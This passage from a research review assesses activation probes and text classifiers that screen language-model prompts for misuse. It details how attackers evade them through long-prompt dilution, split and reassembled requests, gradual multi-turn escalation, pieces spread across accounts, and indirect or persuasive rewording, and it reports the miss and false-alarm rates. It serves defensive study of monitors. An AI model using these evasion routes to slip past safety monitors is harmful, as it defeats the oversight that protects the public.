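| Selected probe, maximum of rolling attention-weighted means | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% |

The linear probe with a mean missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of those in long prompts, which clearly demonstrates dilution. The attention probe missed 87.88% of the attacks in long prompts. It flagged none of the harmless long prompts in Kramár and colleagues' table, although they write that attention probes raise too many false alarms on long prompts.

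The selected probe computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest of these averages. It missed only 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. The attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, but its training took far more compute, so a better pooling rule achieved nearly as much with less.

Taking a maximum can also cause many false positives on long prompts. The linear probe that took the maximum of a running average missed very few attacks in long prompts, but flagged 13.55% of the harmless ones. A probe with 20 attention heads, trained to take the plain maximum of each, caught every attack but flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. Among the classifiers that read text, Gemini 2.5 Flash did fairly well, but the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41% of the attacks.

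These results apply to requests that stay in one piece, because Kramár and colleagues placed each request whole at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last block. A probe could pass this test by detecting one compact harmful passage but might still fail if the same request were spread over the whole prompt.

### Requests that the model reassembles

Some attackers scatter the pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and have the model join them. Cunningham and colleagues found that this could get past Anthropic's previous safeguards, in which one text classifier checked the prompt and another checked the reply without access to the prompt. The first classifier received the request only in fragments, and attackers could evade the second by having the model disguise its answer.

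The model still has to join the pieces before it can help, which gives the defender another chance to catch the request. Cunningham and colleagues report that these attacks often became detectable once the model started replying, because it reassembled the pieces in its reply. So they tried an exchange classifier, a text classifier that judges the reply together with the prompt that produced it. A strange metaphor in the reply may look innocent on its own but much more suspicious next to a prompt that explains how to read it. The classifier checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes them.

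Anthropic compared the two systems by paying people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight. The testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the older system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, so the rate per query fell by slightly more than half.

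That comparison rests on very few events. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would yield about 4.2 vulnerabilities on average, and chance would produce two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. Other evidence also suggests that the exchange classifier was harder to attack. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, which is one reason Anthropic later put it behind a cheaper first check.

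The classifiers in this comparison read text, but the result matters for activation detectors too. A probe that runs during the reply takes the prompt into account, because the activation of each reply token depends on everything before it. Once the model has joined the pieces, the activations may represent the whole request even if the reply is disguised. A probe that reads only the user's input, like those that Kramár and colleagues tested, depends on the model joining the pieces while it is still reading.

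Some evidence suggests that probes can detect split requests. The biology data of He, Sel and colleagues came from attacks that split requests, and their probe performed almost perfectly on it before they added ciphers. But they had trained the probe on similar data, so this result may not carry over to new ways of splitting a request.

Splitting a request in this way can make the answers the attacker gets less accurate. Two attacks that split the request and disguised the reply reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, the more damaging one to 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Cunningham and colleagues did not measure the effect of splitting alone. An attacker who needs to get past only a prompt classifier could skip disguising the reply.

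### Conversations that become harmful gradually

A user can also start with innocent questions and move towards a harmful one over several turns. In the test by Kramár and colleagues, the selected probe missed 26.25% of such attacks, compared with 8.58% of short single prompts. Detectors that missed fewer of these attacks raised more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.51% but flagged 19.67% of the harmless security conversations, and the linear probe with the lowest miss rate flagged three-quarters of them.

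The 26.25% is surprising because these model-written conversations all ended with explicitly malicious requests, so a detector could in principle have caught them by reading the last few messages. One possible explanation is that only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks.

Conversations also create a problem with labels. If a developer labels a whole conversation harmful, the probe learns that its innocent opening is harmful too. The same opening may appear in a harmless conversation with the opposite label, and ordinary training then pushes the probe towards a score of 50% for text that is plainly fine. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by giving each token's error a weight that grows with the token's score:

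$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{\bar{z}_k/T}}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the smoothed score at token $t$, and the constant $T$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The probe receives almost no penalty for giving the opening a low score, as long as it gives a high score somewhere in the harmful part. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and so a large penalty. This suits a detector that runs while the model is writing, because one flag is enough to stop the reply.

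Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, labelled every turn as benign, adversarial or "pivoting", meaning that the user is steering towards something harmful but has not asked for it yet. With these labels, his detectors flagged 0.5% to 2% of harmless synthetic conversations, compared with 50% to 59% when each conversation had a single label.

His detector follows how the activations change from turn to turn. At each user turn it takes the activation of the last token, $v_t$, from a middle layer. The distance moved since the previous turn is $d_t = \lVert v_t - v_{t-1} \rVert$, and the total distance so far is

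$$C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} d_i$$

Kulkarni hypothesizes that an attacker who first builds trust, then changes direction and then escalates will move the activations further than an ordinary user does. The direction varies between attacks, but the total distance is consistently larger. The detector receives $d_t$, $C_t$, the average distance per turn, the change in distance since the last turn, and the cosine similarity between successive activations. A classifier made of many small decision trees combines these five numbers with the activation.

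Kulkarni had a large language model write 1,125 conversations for training and 797 for testing. The test set contained 597 attacks and 200 harmless conversations. On Google's Gemma 3 27B, the detector caught 76.2% of the attacks using the activation alone and 93.8% with the five extra numbers. With the extra numbers, it flagged 7 of the 200 harmless conversations (3.5%). He gives no false-positive rate for the activation alone in this comparison, so it's hard to know how much of the gain came from flagging more readily. Detectors trained for three other model families gave similar results.

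The detectors seem to need the activations as well as the extra numbers. When Kulkarni removed the activations, the detectors still caught 87% to 93% of attacks but flagged 57% to 74% of harmless conversations. Those false alarms would make sense if many ordinary conversations also wander, as when someone asks about a recipe, then a tax form, then a bug in some code.

The detectors did much worse on real conversations. One trained only on the synthetic data flagged 99.1% of harmless conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real chats. Kulkarni then added 1,200 of those chats and 300 attacks from another benchmark to the training data. The best detector caught 89.4% of attacks in a mixed test set and flagged 2.4% of harmless conversations, but on the real chats alone recall was only 47% to 71%. These figures are hard to interpret because a real chat counted as an attack if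 it contained a message that OpenAI's moderation filter had flagged. When he left the other benchmark out of training, the detectors caught none of its attacks.

The gain from 76.2% to 93.8% shows that changes across turns carry some information, at least in conversations written to have distinct phases. It is weak evidence that the detector would work on new kinds of attack. Kulkarni also edited the activations directly to estimate how hard evasion would be, and found that an attacker would have to suppress 80% to 90% of the movement during the harmful turns. But a real attacker chooses words rather than editing activations, and Kulkarni did not test conversations written to avoid the detector. An attacker could also open a new chat, which resets the total distance to zero.

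### Harmless pieces in separate sessions or accounts

The most difficult case for a detector is a harmful task whose pieces are all ordinary requests. The attacker asks for each piece separately, perhaps from different accounts, and combines the answers elsewhere. No conversation contains the harmful request, so the model has no harmful meaning to work out and its activations need not show any harm.

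Attackers already split their requests. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav et al., 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The attackers used Claude against about thirty targets and split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine defensive work. Anthropic recognised the campaign by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

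In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) plotted activations from Llama-3-8B for harmful biology questions, ordinary biology questions, jailbreaks, and the pieces of split questions. The jailbreaks lay close to the harmful questions, while most of the pieces lay close to the ordinary ones. Splitting a question into more pieces made each piece look more harmless. The plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, so a trained probe might find differences that the plot hides. But there may be few differences to find if the pieces really are ordinary questions.

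Text classifiers also performed poorly. Llama Guard 3, an open model for detecting harmful text, had an AUROC of 0.60 on the pieces, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Further training on examples of the same attacks raised its AUROC to 0.76 on the pieces and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

Splitting a request can help an attacker a lot when a safety-trained model refuses direct requests. Asked directly, GPT-5 correctly answered only 1.3% of 50 harmful multiple-choice questions because it refused nearly all of them. With the best splitting method, an attacker who used a weak model to combine GPT-5's answers got 50.6% right. On harmless questions that the strong model would answer anyway, splitting did worse than asking directly.

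Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that better detectors alone can't solve this problem. Suppose three accounts request pieces A, B and C. In one case, a single attacker controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the other, three strangers send the same messages at the same times for their own reasons. The service receives the same data in both cases and, given the same random choices, its model computes the same activations. Any detector that works from the requests must therefore make the same decision in both cases, although blocking is right only in the first. The proof explicitly covers activations, as well as the model's draft replies and anything else the service can compute from what it receives.

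A defender can still stop attacks by blocking harmless people who ask for the same things, and Sun and colleagues calculate how many. For each harmful task, the cheapest method is to block every request for whichever piece the fewest harmless users want. Let $D$ be the number of harmless requests this would block, added up over all tasks. If the defender is willing to block $B$ harmless requests on average, it can use this method with probability $B/D$. When the service can't tell an attacker's requests from anyone else's, no method does better, and the attacker's success rate on the least protected task is at least

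$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{B}{D}\right)$$

In their data, 91 harmful programming tasks shared pieces with 11,393 harmless requests, and $D$ was 1,998. Stopping every attack would mean blocking 17.5% of those harmless requests. If a defender blocked only 1% of them, or about 114, the attacker would succeed about 94% of the time on a single attempt, and more often with retries after being blocked.

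The proof assumes that the attacker's requests are indistinguishable from ordinary ones. This is a strong assumption, because real attackers may phrase their questions oddly or ask for unusual things. Splitting doesn't always work either. Sun and colleagues screened 491 tasks for ones the attacker could complete in pieces, and dropped 229 because the pieces, or the program assembled from them, failed to run. The proof therefore shows that some split attacks are undetectable from the requests alone, but not how common they are.

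Fine-tuning services have the same problem. *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues) shows that checking training examples and requests one at a time can't reliably prevent misuse, because all of them can be individually harmless.

### Monitoring users and groups of accounts

A monitor that sees all the pieces together can do much better. Pramod and colleagues tested text monitors on conversations in which a user split a harmful task into between three and thirteen requests, none of them sufficient by itself. Monitors that judged what the AI agent was doing reached an AUROC of 0.95. But they were poor at identifying when the harm began, and often raised their first flag before the agent's first harmful step or after the task was complete. A late flag doesn't help if the agent has already sent stolen data. Pramod and colleagues did not test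 activation detectors.

If the pieces are in separate sessions, the provider can combine evidence by account. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.60 on single pieces, as Llama Guard does. If scores follow a bell curve and errors are independent, adding up the scores of 20 pieces from one user raises the AUROC to about 0.87. If the user mixes those pieces with 180 ordinary questions, the AUROC is only about 0.64, because the ordinary questions dilute the evidence as ordinary tokens do within a single text.

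Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues use a similar remedy. For each user, they keep up to 30 of the most suspicious requests and have a language model judge them together. Like a maximum over tokens, this prevents ordinary questions from displacing the suspicious ones. It raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for their retrained Llama Guard, so the method needs a model capable enough to connect the requests. Large numbers of ordinary questions still caused many more false positives.

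An attacker with several accounts can defeat monitoring that checks each account separately, so Brown, Bhargav and colleagues group similar requests from different accounts. Their system gives each request a suspicion score and places it in a cluster with related requests. If a cluster collects enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether they belong to one attack. Most requests never reach this last step, and the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

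In one test, cyberattacks were split between agents and hidden among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The system caught 65.8% of the attacks while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A monitor that read each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false-positive rate. With ten times as many harmless conversations, the system caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks, but its false-positive rate was 2.35% to 3.09%. Real services have far more harmless traffic than either test and tolerate far fewer false alarms, so the system's advantage over reading conversations separately could be smaller in practice.

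Six people then spent two months attacking the system with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing the vocabulary between requests could spread an attack over several clusters and delay its detection. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues responded by comparing each request with several related clusters, but they say a determined attacker can still hide. The system also unexpectedly caught many attempts to develop ordinary jailbreaks, because people developing them tend to reuse variants of the same prompt under different accounts.

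Activation detectors could supply such systems with a suspicion score for each request, because they take little enough compute to run on every request. But the scores don't show who is behind an account. Sun and colleagues find that a defence can work if harmless users ask for the sensitive pieces from established, recognisable accounts while attackers use new ones, because the service can then be stricter with new accounts. Otherwise the defence needs information or controls from outside the conversation, such as reliable identity checks, a substantial barrier to opening another account, or some control over what people do with the answers.

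## Reworded requests, and whether detectors read harm or refusal

An attacker with one account and one harmful request can also reword the request. Probes that are almost perfect on ordinary test prompts do much worse on reworded ones, although a probe that detects what the user is asking for should catch both versions equally easily. A likely reason is that harmful and harmless training prompts differ in several ways, and a probe can learn any of them.

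### Vocabulary, judgment and plan

A probe that separates harmful from harmless prompts may have learned to detect alarming vocabulary, the model's judgment of the request, or the model's plan to refuse. These usually occur together on ordinary test prompts. A blunt request for help with a crime contains alarming words, and the model both judges it harmful and plans to refuse. A high AUROC on such prompts therefore doesn't show which one the probe detects.

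Rewording requests can help show whether a probe detects vocabulary, the model's judgment that a request is harmful, or its plan to refuse. If the probe detects vocabulary, slang, technical terms or indirect phrasing will defeat it, and harmless requests with violent words will set it off. A probe that detects the model's judgment should still work when the words change, but it will fail if the attacker changes how the model understands the request, for example by giving a plausible professional reason for it. If the probe detects the plan to refuse, any wording that gets the model to help will also lower the probe's score. That would be the worst case for a safeguard, because the probe would miss the same harmful requests that the model fails to refuse.

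Mishra and colleagues write a detector's score for a prompt $x$ as a mixture:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the model's judgment of the request, $P$ rises with the model's probability of refusing it, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. They call a detector faithful if $J$ dominates its score. $J$ includes judgments that the wording alone supports, so a faithful detector could still be reading little more than the text. Nobody can calculate $a$ and $b$ from the scores, because the model forms its judgment and its plan from the same request. Experiments can still show which of the two a detector follows.

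### Probes that learn words and formats

A detector can learn features of its training data that have nothing to do with harm. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) noticed that every prompt in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful instructions, ended with a full stop, while almost none of the harmless prompts in Alpaca, another popular set, did. A classifier that checked only the final punctuation had an AUROC above 0.99, so he stripped the punctuation before training his own probes.

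Other shortcuts are harder to remove. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and one of two sets of harmful questions. The probes were right at least 98.8% of the time on new prompts from the same sources. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, they recognised between 0% and 30.5% of the requests as harmful, depending on the model and the training data. The probes may have failed because they learned to tell questions from instructions. Both harmful training sets consist mostly of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of instructions.

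Wang and colleagues then tested directly whether the probes relied on format. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased a selection of them to change the sentence patterns but not the meaning, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which contain words like "kill". They therefore seem to have learned both sentence patterns and trigger words.

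This is strong evidence about the probes, but it doesn't show that the activations lack information about harm. The same models classified 96.5% to 100% of prompts correctly when Wang and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was safe, so the models could distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones, and the probes had learned something easier.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) tested probes on harmful requests paired with legitimate ones on the same topic, such as deploying malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes, trained for five models on AdvBench and Alpaca, had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on ordinary prompts but 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. Two classifiers that used only words or letter sequences, trained on the same data, scored 0.535 and 0.567 on these pairs, so the probes had learned more than vocabulary. They were still not accurate enough to be useful.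 At thresholds set on the original data, they caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, so a developer who tested only on XSTest would have missed the problem.

Using a different type of classifier did not fix this. Schwarz trained logistic, kernel-based and small neural-network probes on the same activations, and they flagged at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. Training on his matched pairs worked much better, and on three of the models these probes reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on pairs they had not seen. But a word-based classifier trained the same way reached about 0.955, so most of the distinction was visible in the wording of the pairs, which language models had generated.

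### Separate signals for harm and refusal

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most encouraging evidence for activation detectors. The paper compares activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last formatting token before the reply, where activations may also reflect how the model is about to respond.

Harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses help show whether a detector reads harm or refusal, because the two kinds of detector would give different results on them. At the end of the instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they were closer to those for accepted harmless requests. The activations therefore seemed to follow harm at the end of the instruction and refusal just before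 the reply.

Zhao and colleagues also steered the model, meaning they changed its activations and observed the effect on its behavior. They showed the model a harmless request and asked whether it could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though the same push made the model refuse ordinary harmless requests. A model can apparently be made to refuse a request without representing it as harmful.

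If so, a jailbreak might suppress the refusal while leaving the sign of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues built a detector called Latent Guard to exploit this. It calculates the average activation $\mu_\ell^{+}$ of harmful examples and $\mu_\ell^{-}$ of harmless ones at each layer $\ell$, and checks which average a new prompt's activation $h_\ell$ resembles more:

$$s_{\text{LG}} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\left[\cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{+}) - \cos(h_\ell, \mu_\ell^{-})\right]$$

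The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Latent Guard reads the end of the instruction and flags a prompt if the score is zero or more. According to the summary accompanying *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasive prompts that had jailbroken Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the text classifier Llama Guard 3.

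Llorente-Saguer's results support the claim that harm and refusal are separate. He fitted harm directions in 12 small models from four families, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples each time. The mean AUROC was 0.982, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 79.7%. Four of the models were "abliterated", meaning their weights had been edited to remove the refusal direction. Their AUROC was within 0.003 of that of the unedited versions, so the probes could still detect harm without the refusal mechanism.

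Llorente-Saguer also found that the direction depends on how the probe reads the activations. In the four models trained to follow instructions, the direction found at the last token before the reply was about 73 degrees from the one found by taking the maximum of each activation value across the prompt's tokens. At that angle, moving an activation one unit along one direction moves it about 0.29 units along the other. Removing the first direction from the activations changed the AUROC of probes fitted to the maximum by 0.02 at most. He concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading the activations, and that this direction need not be the feature the model uses.

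Further training usually moved these directions only moderately, but in Gemma 3 the harm direction rotated by 73 degrees between the base model and the instruction-following one. On the instruction-following model, a probe fitted to the base model had a recall of 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted to the instruction-following model itself. Llorente-Saguer used only clean, single-turn English prompts, so his results don't show that any of these directions would still work after an attacker reworded a request.

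### A test on requests where models disagree

Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard and similar detectors much more thoroughly, on 15 open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters from Meta, Alibaba, Google and the research institute AI2. They tried 38 readers, each combining a scoring method, a training set and one of the two positions that Zhao and colleagues compared.

To find out whether a reader follows its own model's plan to refuse, they used prompts that one model refuses and another answers. For models A and B, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that, among those prompts, one that A refused gets a higher score from A's detector than one that A answered. Define $\pi_{BA}$ the same way for B. Then

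$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1.$$

Suppose $\pi_{AB}$ is 0.7. If both detectors score only how bad the request looks, they rank the prompts identically. Because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, $\pi_{BA}$ must then be 0.3, and $\Pi$ is zero. If each detector instead follows its own model's decisions, both probabilities might be 0.7, and $\Pi$ would be 0.4. The test requires no outside judgment of how harmful each prompt is, and differences in how often the two models refuse cancel out.

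On 1,048 prompts from sources outside the training data, the median $\Pi$ for Latent Guard was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 just before the reply. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues calculated each model's probability of opening its reply with a typical refusal word, which is close to a pure measure of the plan. That measure scored 0.45. On a separate set of reworded prompts, the corresponding figures were 0.05, 0.42 and 0.49.

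These results match Zhao and colleagues' finding that the end of the instruction mostly carries information about the request, while the position just before the reply carries much more about the decision. The test can't detect a plan to refuse that all the models share, because such a plan would also give a $\Pi$ of zero. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this and note that every pair of models disagreed on at least 115 prompts, so their plans were far from identical.

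### Near-perfect detectors on reworded prompts

A detector can follow the request rather than the refusal and still be poor at recognising harm. Mishra and colleagues measured this with 2,248 prompts, reworded so that their surface suggests the wrong answer:

- 662 harmful requests in altered wording, such as slang, dialect, technical terms or misspellings
- 750 harmful requests with a persuasive argument that makes them seem legitimate
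- 300 harmful requests rewritten with tactics from known jailbreaks
- 300 harmless requests rewritten with the same kinds of tactics
- 236 harmless requests with one or two violent- or criminal-sounding words, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination"

None of these prompts was optimised against a detector, so this is a static test. On ordinary prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation detector had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On the reworded prompts, Latent Guard fell to a median of 0.62 across the 15 models. A classifier based on counts of words and word pairs reached 0.75 and beat Latent Guard on every model. A linear probe on the activations at the end of the instruction reached 0.81.

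The word-count classifier and the linear probe had 2,000 training examples per class, while the original Latent Guard uses 100. But giving Latent Guard 2,000 per class raised its AUROC only to 0.65. The linear probe reached 0.81, barely better than the 0.79 of a classifier trained on sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model produces to summarise a text. A small neural network trained on the same embeddings also reached 0.81, so the large model's activations were no more useful overall than the embeddings.

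AUROC doesn't show whether a detector adds anything to the model's own refusals, so Mishra and colleagues treated refusal as a detector too. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts and 32.1% of the harmful ones. For each model, they set every detector's threshold to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted the harmful prompts each detector caught.

| Detector | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught |
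|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | not applicable | 32.1% |
| Latent Guard, end of instruction | 0.62 | 22.5% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 0.78 | 43.9% |
| Word-count classifier | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence-embedding classifier | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Linear probe, end of instruction | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 66.8% |

Latent Guard at its intended position caught fewer harmful prompts than the model refused. Moving it to the position just before the reply nearly doubled its recall, but there it tracks the model's decision whether to refuse. Jev is a commercial model that estimates the probability that a text fits a written definition of harm. It sees only the prompt, so its result shows that the text contained much evidence of harm that the other detectors missed. Jev is a much less convenient safeguard than a probe because each check requires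 a call to an outside service.

### Where the extra detections come from

A detector that follows the refusal decision can still catch more than the refusals themselves. A model either refuses or doesn't, but the detector's score can also show that it came close to refusing. Let $\rho$ be the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses, $h_{\text{ref}}$ the detector's recall on those, and $h_{\text{ans}}$ its recall on the ones the model answers. The detector's gain over refusal is

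$$\Delta = -\rho\,(1 - h_{\text{ref}}) + (1 - \rho)\,h_{\text{ans}}.$$

The detector misses some prompts that the model refuses and catches some that it answers. For Latent Guard just before the reply, the median refusal rate is $\rho = 0.32$, and the median flag rates are $h_{\text{ref}} = 0.94$ for refused prompts and $h_{\text{ans}} = 0.18$ for answered ones. The refused prompts it misses are $0.32 \times 0.06$, or about 2% of all prompts, and the answered prompts it catches are $0.68 \times 0.18$, or about 12%. These figures suggest that the detector catches about 10 percentage points more prompts than the model refuses.

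Mishra and colleagues report a median gain of 7.4 points, while subtracting the two recall figures in the table gives 11.8. The gain and the two recall figures are separate medians over 15 models, and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. The formula does work for a single model, such as Gemma-3-12B, which refused 32.5% of the harmful prompts. The detector caught 95% of those and 24% of the rest, which gives $-0.016 + 0.162 = 0.146$ and matches the reported gain of 14.7 points apart from rounding.

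All of the gain comes from requests that the model supposedly answered, but Mishra and colleagues counted any reply as an answer unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. They had another language model check 135 such replies to harmful prompts, and it found that only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. Much of the detector's apparent advantage may therefore come from spotting refusals that the phrase list missed. Some of the advantage is probably real, because three or four of a sample of twelve flagged replies seemed to comply fully.

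With more training data, the linear probe just before the reply got worse as it followed the refusal decision less closely. Its median gain over refusal fell from 8.2 points with 100 examples per class to −2.5 points with 2,000, while its $\Pi$ fell from 0.25 to 0.12. More examples labelled for harm should have improved the probe if it had been reading a judgment of harm.

The same pattern held across all 38 readers. Those with a $\Pi$ of 0.25 or more beat refusal by 4 to 10 points, while those at 0.18 or below gained at most 3 points and did not beat it consistently. No reader had a $\Pi$ between those values. This pattern is a serious problem for anyone who wants an independent check on the model, at least with these methods. Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that combine scores from many tokens, as Google's do, and such a probe might detect a judgment of harm that is spread over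 the prompt.

### Persuasive framing and the choice of threshold

The linear probe's one clear advantage was on harmful requests framed with persuasive arguments. The models refused a median of only 4.7% of these requests, compared with 64.8% of those in altered wording. The persuasive framing also lowered Latent Guard's AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, and more training data did not help. But with 2,000 training examples per class, the linear probe at the end of the instruction ranked the persuasive versions about as well as the originals. Its AUROC on them was 0.11 higher than the sentence-embedding classifier's, and it was higher on all 15 models. Activations seem to contain useful information about persuasive requests that a sentence embedding lacks, although a probe needs many training examples to use it.

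This makes the success Zhao and colleagues reported on persuasive prompts less surprising, but their comparison with Llama Guard 3 depends heavily on thresholds. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the persuasive requests whose plain versions it had flagged. But its ranking of prompts barely changed, so a lower threshold would have let it catch many more of these requests. Its AUROC on persuasive prompts was also 0.119 higher than Latent Guard's.

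The choice of threshold can also make a probe appear to withstand jailbreaks. When Mishra and colleagues set the threshold so that the linear probe flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, it caught 72% of the persuasive requests and 79% of the jailbreaks that the models had answered. But it also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded prompts, so it was largely responding to unusual wording, whether or not the request was harmful.

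These false alarms may matter less in practice than on this benchmark. Few ordinary users wrap harmless questions in jailbreak tactics, so a provider might accept frequent false alarms on such prompts to catch most of the harmful ones. But the ordinary prompts came from the same sources as the training data, so the probe could raise more false alarms on real traffic.

Training on harmless prompts that sound dangerous mostly shifted the false alarms to other kinds of harmless prompts. When Mishra and colleagues set thresholds using only the prompts with violent-sounding words, probes with 2,000 training examples per class beat refusal by 47 to 57 points. But with its threshold set this way, the linear probe at the end of the instruction flagged 59% of the harmless requests written like jailbreaks, while the models refused about 4% of them.

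### Indirect wording changes the model's reading of harm

An attacker may only need to make a request less explicit, without adding an argument or a jailbreak tactic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* tests this with 647 harmful requests, each written in blunt, direct and indirect versions that ask for the same thing. In eight attempts at each version, Google's Gemma-4-31B complied at least once with 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones.

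Two automated graders judged the answers against the original requests, to check whether the indirect requests were just milder and the model was right to answer them. The model had refused 344 requests when they were worded bluntly but answered a softer version of each. For 297 of these, both graders rated at least one answer harmful.

Activation detectors missed most of the indirect requests that the model answered. At thresholds that flagged 1% of real harmless chats, a linear probe caught 21% of these requests, an attention probe 22% and Latent Guard 24%. Some text classifiers did better, and the best caught 55%.

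The reason seems to be that softer wording also weakens the harm signal that Zhao and colleagues identified. The study measures that signal in units of its spread among harmless prompts. Latent Guard's threshold was +2.1. Requests the model refused averaged between +3.1 and +4.9, depending on how blunt they were, while those it answered averaged +1.2 to +1.5. Across the 344 requests, the signal fell by an average of 3.8 units from the blunt version to the softer one. Even a perfect probe of the model's judgment would have missed many of the softer versions, because the judgment had changed along with the wording.

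An attacker can choose a kind of rewording that lowers both the refusal signal and the harm signal. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks suppress refusal but leave the harm signal in place, but it means that detectors can't count on the harm signal surviving every jailbreak.

A steering experiment on Qwen3Guard, a text classifier, suggests that blunt wording, as well as harm, affects its verdict. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Adding the average difference in activations between indirect and blunt wording raised the share to 100% without changing any text. A shift calculated the same way from harmless requests raised it to 96%, while a random shift of equal size had no effect.

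Better training data fixed much of the problem, at least for Qwen3Guard. When its training data included other harmful requests at all three levels of bluntness, its recall rose from 24% to 98% on the indirect requests that Gemma answered, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. Adding harmless requests at all three levels cut those false alarms to 1.1% and lowered recall to 89%. However, this version flagged 9% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 0.4% before any retraining.

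Adding the wrong harmless examples to the training data can make a classifier miss more of the indirect harmful requests. When the training data combined harmful requests in their original wording with dangerous-sounding but harmless prompts from OR-Bench, recall on the indirect requests fell to about 4%. Those harmless prompts are often indirect too, so the classifier had apparently learned that indirect wording is safe. The study did not retrain any activation detectors this way, but Schwarz's success with matched pairs suggests it is worth trying.

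### Rewritten attack prompts on Gemini

In the test closest to a real deployment, described earlier, Kramár and colleagues rewrote cyberattack requests as narratives, and their selected probe missed 42.46% of the rewritten requests. That figure is easier to interpret alongside how often the probe missed the original requests and how often it flagged harmless security questions.

| Detector | Original attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Harmless security questions flagged |
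|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 8.58% | 42.46% | 6.71% |
| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 27.61% | 5.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text | 16.01% | 33.87% | 6.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.58% | 20.65% | 14.09% |
| Attention-trained probe, taking maxima | 8.35% | 3.94% | 17.45% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe missed the same share of the original attacks, but rewriting multiplied the probe's misses by about five and Flash's by 2.4. Part of Flash's advantage probably comes from flagging more readily, since it flagged twice as many harmless security questions as the probe. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a fairer comparison because it flagged as many of those questions as the probe did. Pro missed more of the original attacks than the probe but fewer of the rewritten ones, which suggests that reading the text makes a detector more robust to this kind of rewriting.

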